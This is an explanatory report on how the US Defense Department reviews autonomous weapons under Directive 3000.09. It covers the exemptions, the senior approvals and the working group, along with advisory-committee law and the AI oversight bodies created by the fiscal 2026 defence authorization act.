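# Advisory bodies and safety standards for autonomous weapons in defence procurement

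## What is reviewed when a military buys an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Militaries have fielded a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles heading for ships and bases. Cheap drones and machine learning have made many more of them practical. Before a military buys one, officials have to decide whether it is lawful, safe and effective, and whether people keep enough control over what it attacks. These officials can seldom examine the weapon themselves, so they rely on lawyers, engineers and testers, and on advisory groups that pull the findings together.

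The United States has the most detailed written process. Its main document is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though even people who run weapons programmes have believed it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that no department policy contained such a rule.

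### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is fully autonomous but needs no machine learning. According to Allen's description for CSIS, in autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radio emissions it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a matching source without human approval.

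An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch and override it but need not approve each engagement. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on American warships, can fire by itself because the crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but sailors can stop it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Brian Hall, then an autonomy analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, cited Phalanx and a similar system that protects land bases as evidence that the United States had long used lethal force autonomously in defence.

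A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a small American drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that an operator flew earlier versions for most of the journey, and the drone's guidance could then pursue the chosen target even if the data link failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) puts fire-and-forget missiles in the same class. It also matches the three classes to phrases common in public debate, with a human "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

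An operator may select a group of targets instead of a single one, but the directive limits this to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Selecting every tank of a given model would be too broad. Just Security describes a case that this wording doesn't settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

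The same hardware can also change class depending on how people use it. Anduril, an American defence company, sells a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets by itself, and markets it with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack, so Just Security concluded that a potentially autonomous weapon was reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one. Which checks apply to a purchase depends on the weapon's class. Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if the department does not intend to use any of its modes autonomously. Acquisition rules are supposed to make the buyer record that finding in writing before formal development and again before fielding.

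### Four checks

If a military wants to buy a new radar-hunting drone like the Harpy, four groups will examine it. A favourable finding from one group is weak evidence of what the other three will find.

Lawyers review whether international law prohibits the weapon entirely or in the uses its buyer plans. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. Britain and France are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy, and the directive requires a legal review whenever a service plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A lawyer reviewing the drone would want to know whether its library can distinguish an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport. A favourable review clears the weapon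 for purchase, but the commander who launches the drone must still obey the law of war in each attack.

Safety engineers look for ways the weapon could accidentally hurt people or wreck equipment, whether in a depot, on a truck or in flight. In the United States they use Military Standard 882E, a common method for finding hazards and deciding who may accept the remaining risk. Hall described a further joint review of the storage, handling, transport and use of any munition that the services might use in joint operations. With the drone, the engineers would worry that the warhead might arm too early or that the drone might turn back towards the radar of the unit that launched it.

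Test and evaluation measures how well the weapon performs. Engineers use developmental trials to correct the design, then troops use the weapon in operational trials under realistic conditions, against an opponent who uses jamming and decoys. Verification is checking that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation is checking that the specification serves the intended use. A radar-hunting drone might pass verification because it recognises every radar in its library, yet fail validation because enemy crews switch their radars off when they hear it coming.

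In the policy review, senior officials ask whether the weapon's design and the plans for its use let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. The right amount of involvement varies with the weapon and the setting. For the drone, the reviewers would look at how a commander limits the area and hours of its search. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within such limits, the directive requires it to break off the engagement or get further input from an operator.

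Only some weapons need the policy review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons such as Phalanx in several defensive uses. Exempt weapons still need the other three checks. The checks are easy to confuse because the officials who conduct the policy review must also confirm that the lawyers have completed their review and that the safety and test evidence is in order, though they don't repeat that work.

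### The order of a purchase

A purchase begins with a requirement, in which a military service states what it needs and why existing equipment is inadequate. Hall placed the first assessment of risk at this stage, with the sponsor weighing the hazards of an autonomous capability against its benefit and officials comparing the planned use with policy and law. He was describing the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which the department ordered closed in August 2025, so the offices and forms have changed. The 2023 directive still refers reviewers to that system's manual.

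Companies and military laboratories then build prototypes, safety engineers start their list of hazards, and trials show whether the idea works. Senior officials do not have to approve the weapon's autonomy until formal development, when the department commits to engineering a product. The directive dates this stage from "Milestone B", the decision that opens full engineering work, for the largest programmes, and from the end of the preliminary design review for others. By then, the programme must have a preliminary legal review and plans for testing, and the first round of the senior review, the directive's extra approval by top officials, must be complete. Hall wrote that the initial safety assurance should also be finished by this point.

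Developmental and operational trials follow, and they must include a search for behaviour that the designers did not anticipate. The directive applies the same testing duties to every purchasing route, fast or slow. Before fielding, the lawyers complete their review and top officials decide a second time. A weapon counts as fielded when the department makes it available for operational use, however it was bought. This includes a prototype that a commander takes to war, but not one on a test range.

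Reviews continue after delivery. Programme staff collect data from weapons in service, and testers must check that critical safety features still work after later changes. A modification can also require a new legal review, and if it is large enough, the top officials must review the weapon again.

Nearly all of these duties fall on the buyer, which in the United States usually means a military service, a defence agency or Special Operations Command. A new command for drones may soon join them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials planning the command were to consult Congress by December 31, 2026 about giving it its own acquisition powers. The directive assigns a buyer's duties to Special Operations Command by name and treats the other combatant commands as users, so a new command that bought its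 own weapons would presumably have to be named too.

### Advising, approving and setting standards

Advisory bodies, approving officials and standards bodies have different powers over a purchase. An advisory body gathers evidence and makes a recommendation, which the official who receives it may disregard. An approving official decides whether to approve a particular weapon and is accountable for that decision. A standards body may never examine a particular weapon, but it specifies which hazards every weapon of a certain kind must control, to what level, and what evidence is needed to show this. Its decisions can therefore affect more weapons than an approving official's, provided somebody refuses weapons that don't meet the standard.

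In the American process, the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises the senior reviewers, who make the decision. The Department of Defense created the group, a body of officials, in its 2023 directive. When the department announced it, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that senior reviewers were still "ultimately making the call" and that the group would help assemble the information they needed (Breaking Defense, 2023).

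Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability, and the director of operational test and evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials. The chief digital and artificial intelligence officer issues guidance on testing AI. All three offices send representatives to the working group, which cannot issue standards itself. A 2026 proposal would write into law an advisory group that could issue them.

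### Why learned software strains the process

This sequence of checks suits hardware. Engineers specify a gun mount, testers test a few, officials approve the design, and the mounts built later behave much like the ones tested. Conventional software is harder to test exhaustively, but an engineer can at least read the rule that makes a Harpy dive.

In machine learning, developers run a learning algorithm over a large set of examples instead of writing rules. The resulting model recognises tanks through numerical patterns that no one specified. A requirement can state how often the model should be right under given conditions, but it cannot list what the model will do in every possible scene. Verification therefore provides less assurance than it does for a gun mount, and more depends on whether the training and test data resemble the place where the weapon will be used.

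Developers also retrain a weapon's model on new data when, for example, the enemy repaints its vehicles or the war moves from desert to forest, and the model's behaviour may shift in ways they did not intend. In his commentary for CSIS, Allen asked whether each retraining would require the whole senior review again, and warned that this might turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. He proposed that reviewers instead judge the update process: how developers produce new training data, how testers clear an update, and which new features would require another review. He noted that car regulators handle software updates in a similar way.

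The directive, reissued the following year, partly addressed this. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Testers must check smaller changes for any new "operating state", or status that the system can be in. The Congressional Research Service interprets this as a duty to test again when machine learning alters the operating state. But the directive does not specify how much difference is substantial. A retrained model could also start to choose different targets while the weapon moves through the same states of searching, tracking and attacking. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the director of operational testing would largely decide how much testing is needed.

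Before a military fields an autonomous weapon, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safeguard, but someone must also test each correction, which takes time.

On June 5, 2026, the president signed a memorandum ordering the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande welcomed the order and argued that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also include software that assigns targets to whole groups of drones. In a June letter to the secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing. The 90 days ended in early September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

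## The US senior review and the working group that prepares it

Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon needs the senior review unless its intended use falls into an exempt category. The directive includes a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon is exempt. Several of the chart's questions require judgment, and a military service can ask the working group for advice on them.

### Which weapons need the review

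The directive excludes some systems, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire, and unarmed drones. It also excludes cyber weapons, however autonomous they are. Horowitz told reporters that several other policies already covered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

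Among the weapons that the directive does cover, four uses are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode that the department intends to use autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that arrive very fast or in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels deployed on operations;
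- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disabling a vehicle's electronics.

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A gun that selects human targets by itself needs the review even if a soldier is watching and can stop it. A supervised weapon also needs the review if it is used to attack rather than defend.

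The 2023 text widened these exemptions. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted the original directive. He pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2012 version exempted a supervised weapon only if people were in the same place and could physically shut it down. The department dropped that condition, so it can now put a supervised Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, on an uncrewed ship without asking senior officials. Scharre also noted that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to fast or massed attacks. Read literally, it would let a supervised weapon protect a drone boat from a single slow attacker without a senior review.

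An exemption covers a particular use of a weapon, so the weapon can lose it without any change to the hardware. If a commander wanted an exempt anti-missile gun to fire by itself at people approaching a base, that use would first need senior approval. The Department of Defense made combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without that approval.

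### Two approvals

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the American military. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman decide again, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. The official who accepted the technical plan therefore does not vote on the finished weapon. Scharre traced this swap to 2018, when the department split one large acquisition office in two.

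All three have to agree, so any one of them can stop a weapon. If one refuses, the flow chart ends in an instruction not to develop or field the weapon. The directive has no appeal procedure, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

The officials check a different list each time.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
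| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The design keeps engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate item |
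| Failure and interference | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Protections are in place, and staff monitor changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials, including possible enemy action | Trials have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the weapon and switch its functions on and off |
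| AI | Plans exist for meeting the department's AI ethical principles | Deployment and use will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

Officials consider most of these items as plans or design features before development, then as results before fielding. The exception is the risk to non-targets, which they consider before development, when nobody has measured it. The fielding list has no matching item requiring them to compare the measured risk with the one they accepted. They would probably still see some of the evidence, since the legal review and the trials both bear on harm to bystanders.

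None of the items contains a number. The directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expected to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be. Without a threshold, the three approvers have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

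Scharre found that the 2023 text was looser than the 2012 version in some places and stricter in others. It requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, rather than to "ensure" that it will. The 2012 version required only a time limit on engagements, but the 2023 text added a geographic limit. Scharre took this to mean that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on where or how long it operates.

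### What the working group does

The working group's formal task is to help the three approvers consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests" before each decision. In practice, it gets testers, lawyers, engineers and military planners to look at the same weapon before their superiors vote on it.

The working group also advises representatives of a military service, Special Operations Command or a defence agency that wants a weapon. They can ask whether the weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to find, but manufacturers have no right to ask. The directive sets no earliest date for such a request, so a service could bring a rough concept years before it submits anything. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Horowitz described the group as "essentially a clearing house" for people with questions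 about systems they were developing.

Ten offices send representatives to the working group. Six are on the civilian side of the department: those of the three under secretaries who take part in the approvals, the general counsel, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, and the director of operational test and evaluation. The other four belong to the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They cover strategy and policy, communications and cyber, force structure and resources, and legal advice. Every member must be a permanent federal employee or an active-duty service member. The military services have no seats, although they bring most of the cases.

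The under secretary for policy appoints the group's chair, supervises the group and approves its charter. Requests for a senior review also go to the under secretary, marked for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the post that Horowitz held in 2023. Scharre noted that the 2012 directive had not told a service where to send its request. The new arrangement fixes that, but it gives the under secretary, who is one of the three approvers, considerable influence over what the other two see. The other two have their own staff in the group, which should make it harder to keep an awkward finding from them.

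The group's main product is what Horowitz, speaking to Breaking Defense, called the "paper package" for the approvers. The directive does not list the package's contents, but the approvers have to verify each item in the table above, so the package presumably needs a document for each. That would mean a description of the weapon and its planned use, a safety and cybersecurity analysis, test plans or results, the legal review, and evidence on AI and, before fielding, on training. The directive also sets no deadline or voting rule for the group and no procedure for recording a member's dissent. If such rules exist, they are in the charter or in the under secretary's guidance.

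The group cannot approve or reject a weapon, grant a waiver, or make the final decision on whether a weapon needs the review. A service that believes its weapon is exempt records that finding in its acquisition paperwork and continues the acquisition. Scharre welcomed this record as a "box" that officials must tick. Under the 2012 directive, a weapon could pass through the acquisition process without anyone having to ask whether it needed the review. But the current directive doesn't require the group to verify these records. If a service wrongly decides that its weapon is semi-autonomous and never asks for advice, the group may not hear about the weapon.

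### An approved weapon with a new target list

Suppose the US Army has a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Senior officials have approved both its development and its fielding for use against three types of mobile air-defence vehicle in open desert. Its crew sets a search area up to ten kilometres across and a time limit of one hour. After launch, the munition has no data link and chooses its targets by itself, using a camera and a recognition model. The Army now wants to install a new recognition model and add military supply trucks to the target list. The airframe, warhead and search limits will stay the same.

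No exemption applies, because the munition attacks without supervision. The Army therefore has to compare the modified munition with the approved one on the five features in the directive's rule for modified weapons, and determine whether the earlier approval still covers it.

At least two of the five, the algorithms and the targets, have changed here, and the addition of trucks is almost certainly enough to require a new review. Few civilians drive anything that resembles an air-defence vehicle, but many drive trucks, so the risk to non-targets is no longer the one that officials accepted. If the Army had changed only the model and kept the three original targets, the answer would be much less clear and would depend on how differently the new model behaved. The wording of the earlier approval matters too. If officials had approved the munition for "military vehicles" in general, the Army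 could argue that supply trucks were already covered. Scharre called the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential", and in a case like this one it probably matters more than any other part of the directive.

The Army would be wise to ask the working group first. The Army secretary would then be responsible for submitting the munition to the under secretary for policy and the other two approvers, before development and again before fielding. The first review is hard to time because a software update to a finished weapon may have neither a Milestone B nor a preliminary design review to mark the start of formal development. The Army and the group would have to agree on an equivalent point, or engineers might finish the new model before anyone had reviewed the plan for it.

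For the decision on development, the group would need the earlier approval and a list of all changes since then. It would want to know how the developers collected their pictures of trucks, whether a commander can remove trucks from the target list near a town, and how much civilian traffic crosses a typical search area. It would also need a revised safety analysis, a preliminary legal review, and a test plan that covers civilian trucks, decoys and trucks partly hidden under nets.

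Before fielding, the group would need test results instead of a test plan. It would collect figures on how often the model mistook a civilian truck for a military one, and evidence that crews understood when this was likely to happen. It would also need the completed legal review, a demonstration that engineers could correct the model quickly, and a plan for detecting changes in conditions once the system was in use, such as an enemy starting to move supplies in civilian trucks.

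The Army's programme office would produce nearly all of this. The directive gives the group no test range and no budget for trials, and the offices that send the members pay for their travel. The members can, however, compare documents that different specialists wrote separately, which could conflict even if each looks sound on its own. For example, the lawyers might have assumed that crews would use the munition only far from main roads, while the Army's concept of use calls for using it to hunt supply convoys along a highway.

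The group might also suggest a narrower design, in which the munition attacks trucks only after an operator has selected them. Attacks on trucks would then be semi-autonomous, but the munition would need a data link or some other way to receive the selection. The new model would still select air-defence vehicles by itself, so the Army would have to show that the change of algorithm alone was not substantial.

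### The known record

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet had to put any weapon through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited this statement and a Congressional Research Service report from the same year, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the review.

A count of zero after more than six years has several possible explanations. The exemptions may have covered everything the department was close to buying, since missile defences and guided missiles made up most of what it had. Services may also have avoided projects that would need the review. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems. And because the acquisition process had no formal check for the review, a weapon that needed it could have gone without it. The spokesperson's statement is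 consistent with all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence of how strict the review was.

After the 2023 revision, the department stopped giving even this much information. DefenseScoop asked repeatedly that year whether any weapon had been through the updated process, and spokespeople replied that they could not comment on particular systems. In August 2023 a senior official who worked on autonomy and AI said, "We have started that process," but declined to say more because the details were classified. The remark suggests that at least one weapon was under review by then, though the official may only have meant that staff had begun to set up the new procedure.

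Little information has been released since. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. It did not count supervised systems in that category. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department in June 2026 as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. Congress has ordered yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so its defence committees may know more. The public record does not appear to name any weapon that senior officials have approved, rejected or sent back for changes.

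Officials have sometimes described the policy in misleading ways. In June 2026 a defence official said in a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department used autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require a human in the loop. Colonel Pelini made the same mistake in 2021, and War on the Rocks has complained that think tanks and world leaders often do too. If the official was describing practice rather than the text, the statement would imply that the department had never used a weapon without a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with its decades of experience with Phalanx.

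### A usable process or a permissive one

Horowitz described the working group as good governance that left the approval requirements unchanged. Scharre similarly said it put the "bureaucratic machinery" in place to support a review that had existed mostly on paper. Both had a stake in the directive, since Horowitz was the official responsible for the update and Scharre had led the original drafting group. But the directive's text supports them on the practical points, because a service now knows where to send a request, whom to ask for advice and when to record that it doesn't need a review.

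Some outside observers also thought the changes would make autonomous weapons easier to build. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the extra layers might sound daunting but were meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers". Klare (2023) also wrote that the new version seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal.

Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, found that the 2023 directive did not radically change the 2012 policy and kept several of its loopholes, including the waiver. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, which drew on a joint analysis with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could facilitate the development of these weapons rather than control it.

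The two sides disagree more about the directive's purpose than about its effects. Horowitz and Scharre judge it as a way to get weapons examined properly before the military uses them, so they prefer a procedure that people can follow to one they avoid. Human Rights Watch judges it as a restraint. By that standard, a working group that helps the services prepare for the review does not help unless the approvers sometimes refuse, and the wider exemptions Scharre identified mean that some weapons that once needed approval no longer do.

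On the available evidence, the group probably makes the process easier to use, but the published record doesn't show whether it makes weapons safer. It would help to know how many weapons the services have submitted, how many they changed on the group's advice, and how many the approvers rejected. The department could release those totals without naming any weapon.

### The 2026 revision

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the same approvers, waiver and working group as the 2023 text. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision of that text, but there appears to have been no new version by early December.

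The yearly reviews ordered by the memorandum are not quite the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although CSIS described them that way. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required officials to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years, and set November 21, 2022 as the date on which it would otherwise expire. Its replacement came out two months after that date, so there is precedent for a late revision. A yearly cycle is new, though, and it could affect weapons that take several years to develop, because a service might get its first approval under one set of criteria and seek the second under another.

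The memorandum leaves the content of the revision fairly open. It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also orders standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, which might eventually give the working group a common way to assess the test results it receives. It mentions neither the senior review nor the group, so the department could keep both, shorten the review or abolish it.

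Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deployed. Gallego was less confident, and warned in his June letter that an adversary might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to make an allied country restrict American access to its bases or airspace. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office leading the department's drone effort, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26, and had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after he sent the letter.

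## How an advisory body is chartered

The Department of Defense created the working group by issuing a directive, so it can redesign or abolish the group by issuing another. The revision the president ordered in June 2026 gives it a chance to do so without Congress's approval. Some other advisory bodies are harder to remove, and some must publish their charters and open their meetings to the public. How hard a body is to remove and how much it must disclose depend mostly on who created it and whether all its members work for the government.

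### Three legal forms

| | Group created by directive | Body created by statute | Federal advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The working group | AI Futures Steering Committee | Science, Technology and Innovation Board |
| Members | Officials and serving officers | Whoever Congress specifies | At least one person from outside government |
| Who can create it | The department | Congress | Congress, the president or the department |
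| Who can change or end it | The department | Congress, which often sets an end date in advance | Its creator; it also lapses after two years unless renewed or a statute sets another term |
| Contents of the charter | No general law prescribes them | The statute does most of a charter's work | Ten items that a general law prescribes |
| Public meetings | No | Only if a law requires them | Yes, except for classified and other protected matters |
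| Reports to | The official named in the directive | The officials or congressional committees named in the statute | The official named in the charter |

The last two forms overlap, because Congress can create a federal advisory committee by statute. The Pentagon calls such a committee "non-discretionary" and one that the secretary chose to create "discretionary". Officials sorted dozens of boards this way in a list attached to *DoD Advisory Committees*, a Department of Defense memo from early 2021. Congress had exempted two of these boards from the general law on advisory committees. Those two advise the National Security Agency and the agency that runs spy satellites.

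Congress also has some oversight of the directive. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law and AI, a law for fiscal 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and explain why. If the department abolished the working group, legislators would therefore learn of it only afterwards.

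### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers any committee, board, panel, task force or similar group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), it excludes a group made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers and employees. The Act does not apply to the working group because the group has no outside members. If the department gave a seat to even one university engineer, the group would probably need a public charter and have to announce its meetings.

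The Pentagon applied the same test to itself in the 2021 memo. The defence secretary ordered every part of the department to certify that it had no undeclared group with even one outside member. Any such group had to stop work until officials determined its legal status.

Congress stated in the Act that it wanted to limit the number of committees, know who sat on them and what they cost, and stop special interests from steering their advice. These worries mainly concern outsiders. Officials already answer to superiors and follow government ethics rules, and a department could hardly function if it had to announce every meeting between them. The exclusion for groups of officials is reasonable as a general rule, but it applies whatever a group's subject, even when the group examines new weapons.

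Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, the head of an agency, such as the defence secretary, can create an advisory committee without a new law. The secretary must first consult the General Services Administration, which supervises advisory committees across the government. The secretary must also state on record that the committee is in the public interest and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

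Whoever creates a committee must make its membership "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions it has to perform. They must also protect its advice from inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints its members. The Act does not define balance, so for a committee on autonomous weapons, a secretary could plausibly claim to comply by seeking a balance between the services and their suppliers, or between engineers and humanitarian lawyers.

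Meetings are open by default. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the agency has to announce each meeting, let people attend and submit statements, and keep minutes. It can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information, among other reasons, but the agency's head must put the reason in writing. A committee that studied test results for autonomous weapons would probably do much of its work in private, though outsiders would still know that it existed, who its members were and why its meetings were closed.

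A committee expires after two years unless its creator renews it or a statute sets a different lifetime, and renewal requires a new charter. The General Services Administration reviews every committee each year and can recommend that the agency merge or abolish it.

Under the Act, committees may only give advice unless a statute or presidential directive specifically gives them more power. Congress could therefore let a committee of outsiders issue safety standards, but the defence secretary alone could not give a committee that power.

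### What a charter has to settle

Under the U.S. Code, a federal advisory committee may not meet or take any action until officials have filed its charter with the head of the agency and the congressional committees that oversee it. The charter must cover ten items. A recent example is the *Charter* (2026) of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, the Pentagon's main outside board on research and new technology.

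| Required item | What the board's charter provides |
|---|---|
| Official name | Science, Technology, and Innovation Board |
| Objectives and scope | Independent advice on the department's work in science, technology and innovation |
| Time needed | Continuing |
| Who receives the advice | The secretary or deputy secretary, through the under secretary for research and engineering |
| Who provides support | The same under secretary's office |
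| Duties, and the legal authority for any beyond advice | Advice in response to written tasks from those three officials |
| Yearly cost in money and staff time | About $7.1 million, including three full-time staff |
| Number of meetings | About four a year |
| End date | Two years after filing, unless the department renews it |
| Filing date | February 25, 2026 |

The charter also contains rules that the Act's list does not require. It caps the board at 40 members, who serve without pay for terms of one to four years. The secretary or deputy secretary must renew each appointment annually, so a member who gives unwelcome advice can lose their seat without a formal dismissal. A federal official attends every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the discussion. Subcommittees must bring their findings to the full board and may not report directly to the department.

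Two of the charter's rules would prevent the board from doing the working group's job. The board works only on tasks assigned to it in writing, so its members cannot open an inquiry into a weapon that worries them. It also cannot advise on individual procurements. This is a sensible precaution, since an expert who also works for a defence company could otherwise judge a rival's product. The board could recommend how the Army should test recognition models in general, but not whether it should buy a particular loitering munition.

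Besides the ten items, a good charter for a body that reviews weapons would establish what test data the members can demand, how quickly they must answer, how they record disagreements, and whether an official who rejects their advice has to explain why. The Act requires a response only to committees that advise the president, so it does not oblige the Pentagon to respond to its own boards. Within a year of a presidential committee's public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what the government will do about it, or why it will do nothing.

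### Two bodies in the fiscal 2026 defence law

Congress puts many of its instructions on military AI into the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law on defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act, enacted in December 2025, ordered the defence secretary to create two bodies to deal with AI across the department, including in weapons.

The AI Futures Steering Committee is the more senior of the two. Senator Mike Rounds proposed it in July 2025 as a committee on artificial general intelligence, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* cited a definition of artificial general intelligence as hypothetical AI that can match or exceed human abilities at any task. The U.S. Congress broadened the committee's name in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025),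 which required the secretary to set it up by April 1, 2026.

The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the body. The other named members are the second-ranking officers of five military services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. The secretary may add other members, including representatives of "innovation centers", which belong to regional networks that can include companies and universities. If one of those representatives came from outside government, the Federal Advisory Committee Act might apply, because section 1535 contains no exemption from it.

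The committee has six tasks. It must write a policy for adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, forecast which technologies could lead to general intelligence, and study how such systems would affect the department's networks and commanders. It must also assess how adversaries might use advanced AI and develop ways to counter them. The task most relevant to autonomous weapons is to write a strategy for overseeing the AI, which must include guardrails to maintain appropriate human decision-making and an assessment of people's ability to override the AI. The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress by January 31, 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

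The chief digital and artificial intelligence officer heads the other body, a team for assessing AI models. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), its members represent the research under secretary, the department's chief information officer, the services' acquisition executives, and the AI and information chiefs of the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. The working group helps with one weapon at a time, but this team must write a framework for the whole department, with performance standards, test procedures, and documentation and security requirements. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use and develop a process for approving uses of AI.

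Its timetable runs for five years:

- By June 1, 2026, the secretary sets up the team.
- By January 1, 2027, the secretary chooses organisations to lead on particular kinds of AI application.
- By June 1, 2027, the team completes its framework.
- By January 1, 2028, the secretary finishes assessing all "major" AI systems under the framework.
- By June 30, 2030, the secretary names a successor to the team, which closes on December 31 of that year.

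The secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step due by January 2028. After the team closes, Congress will get yearly reports on the team's successor for three years.

Neither statute names the under secretary for policy or the director of operational test and evaluation, both of whom have central roles under the directive. The secretary can add representatives of both officials. Without them, the two bodies could produce rules on human control or testing that do not fit the directive.

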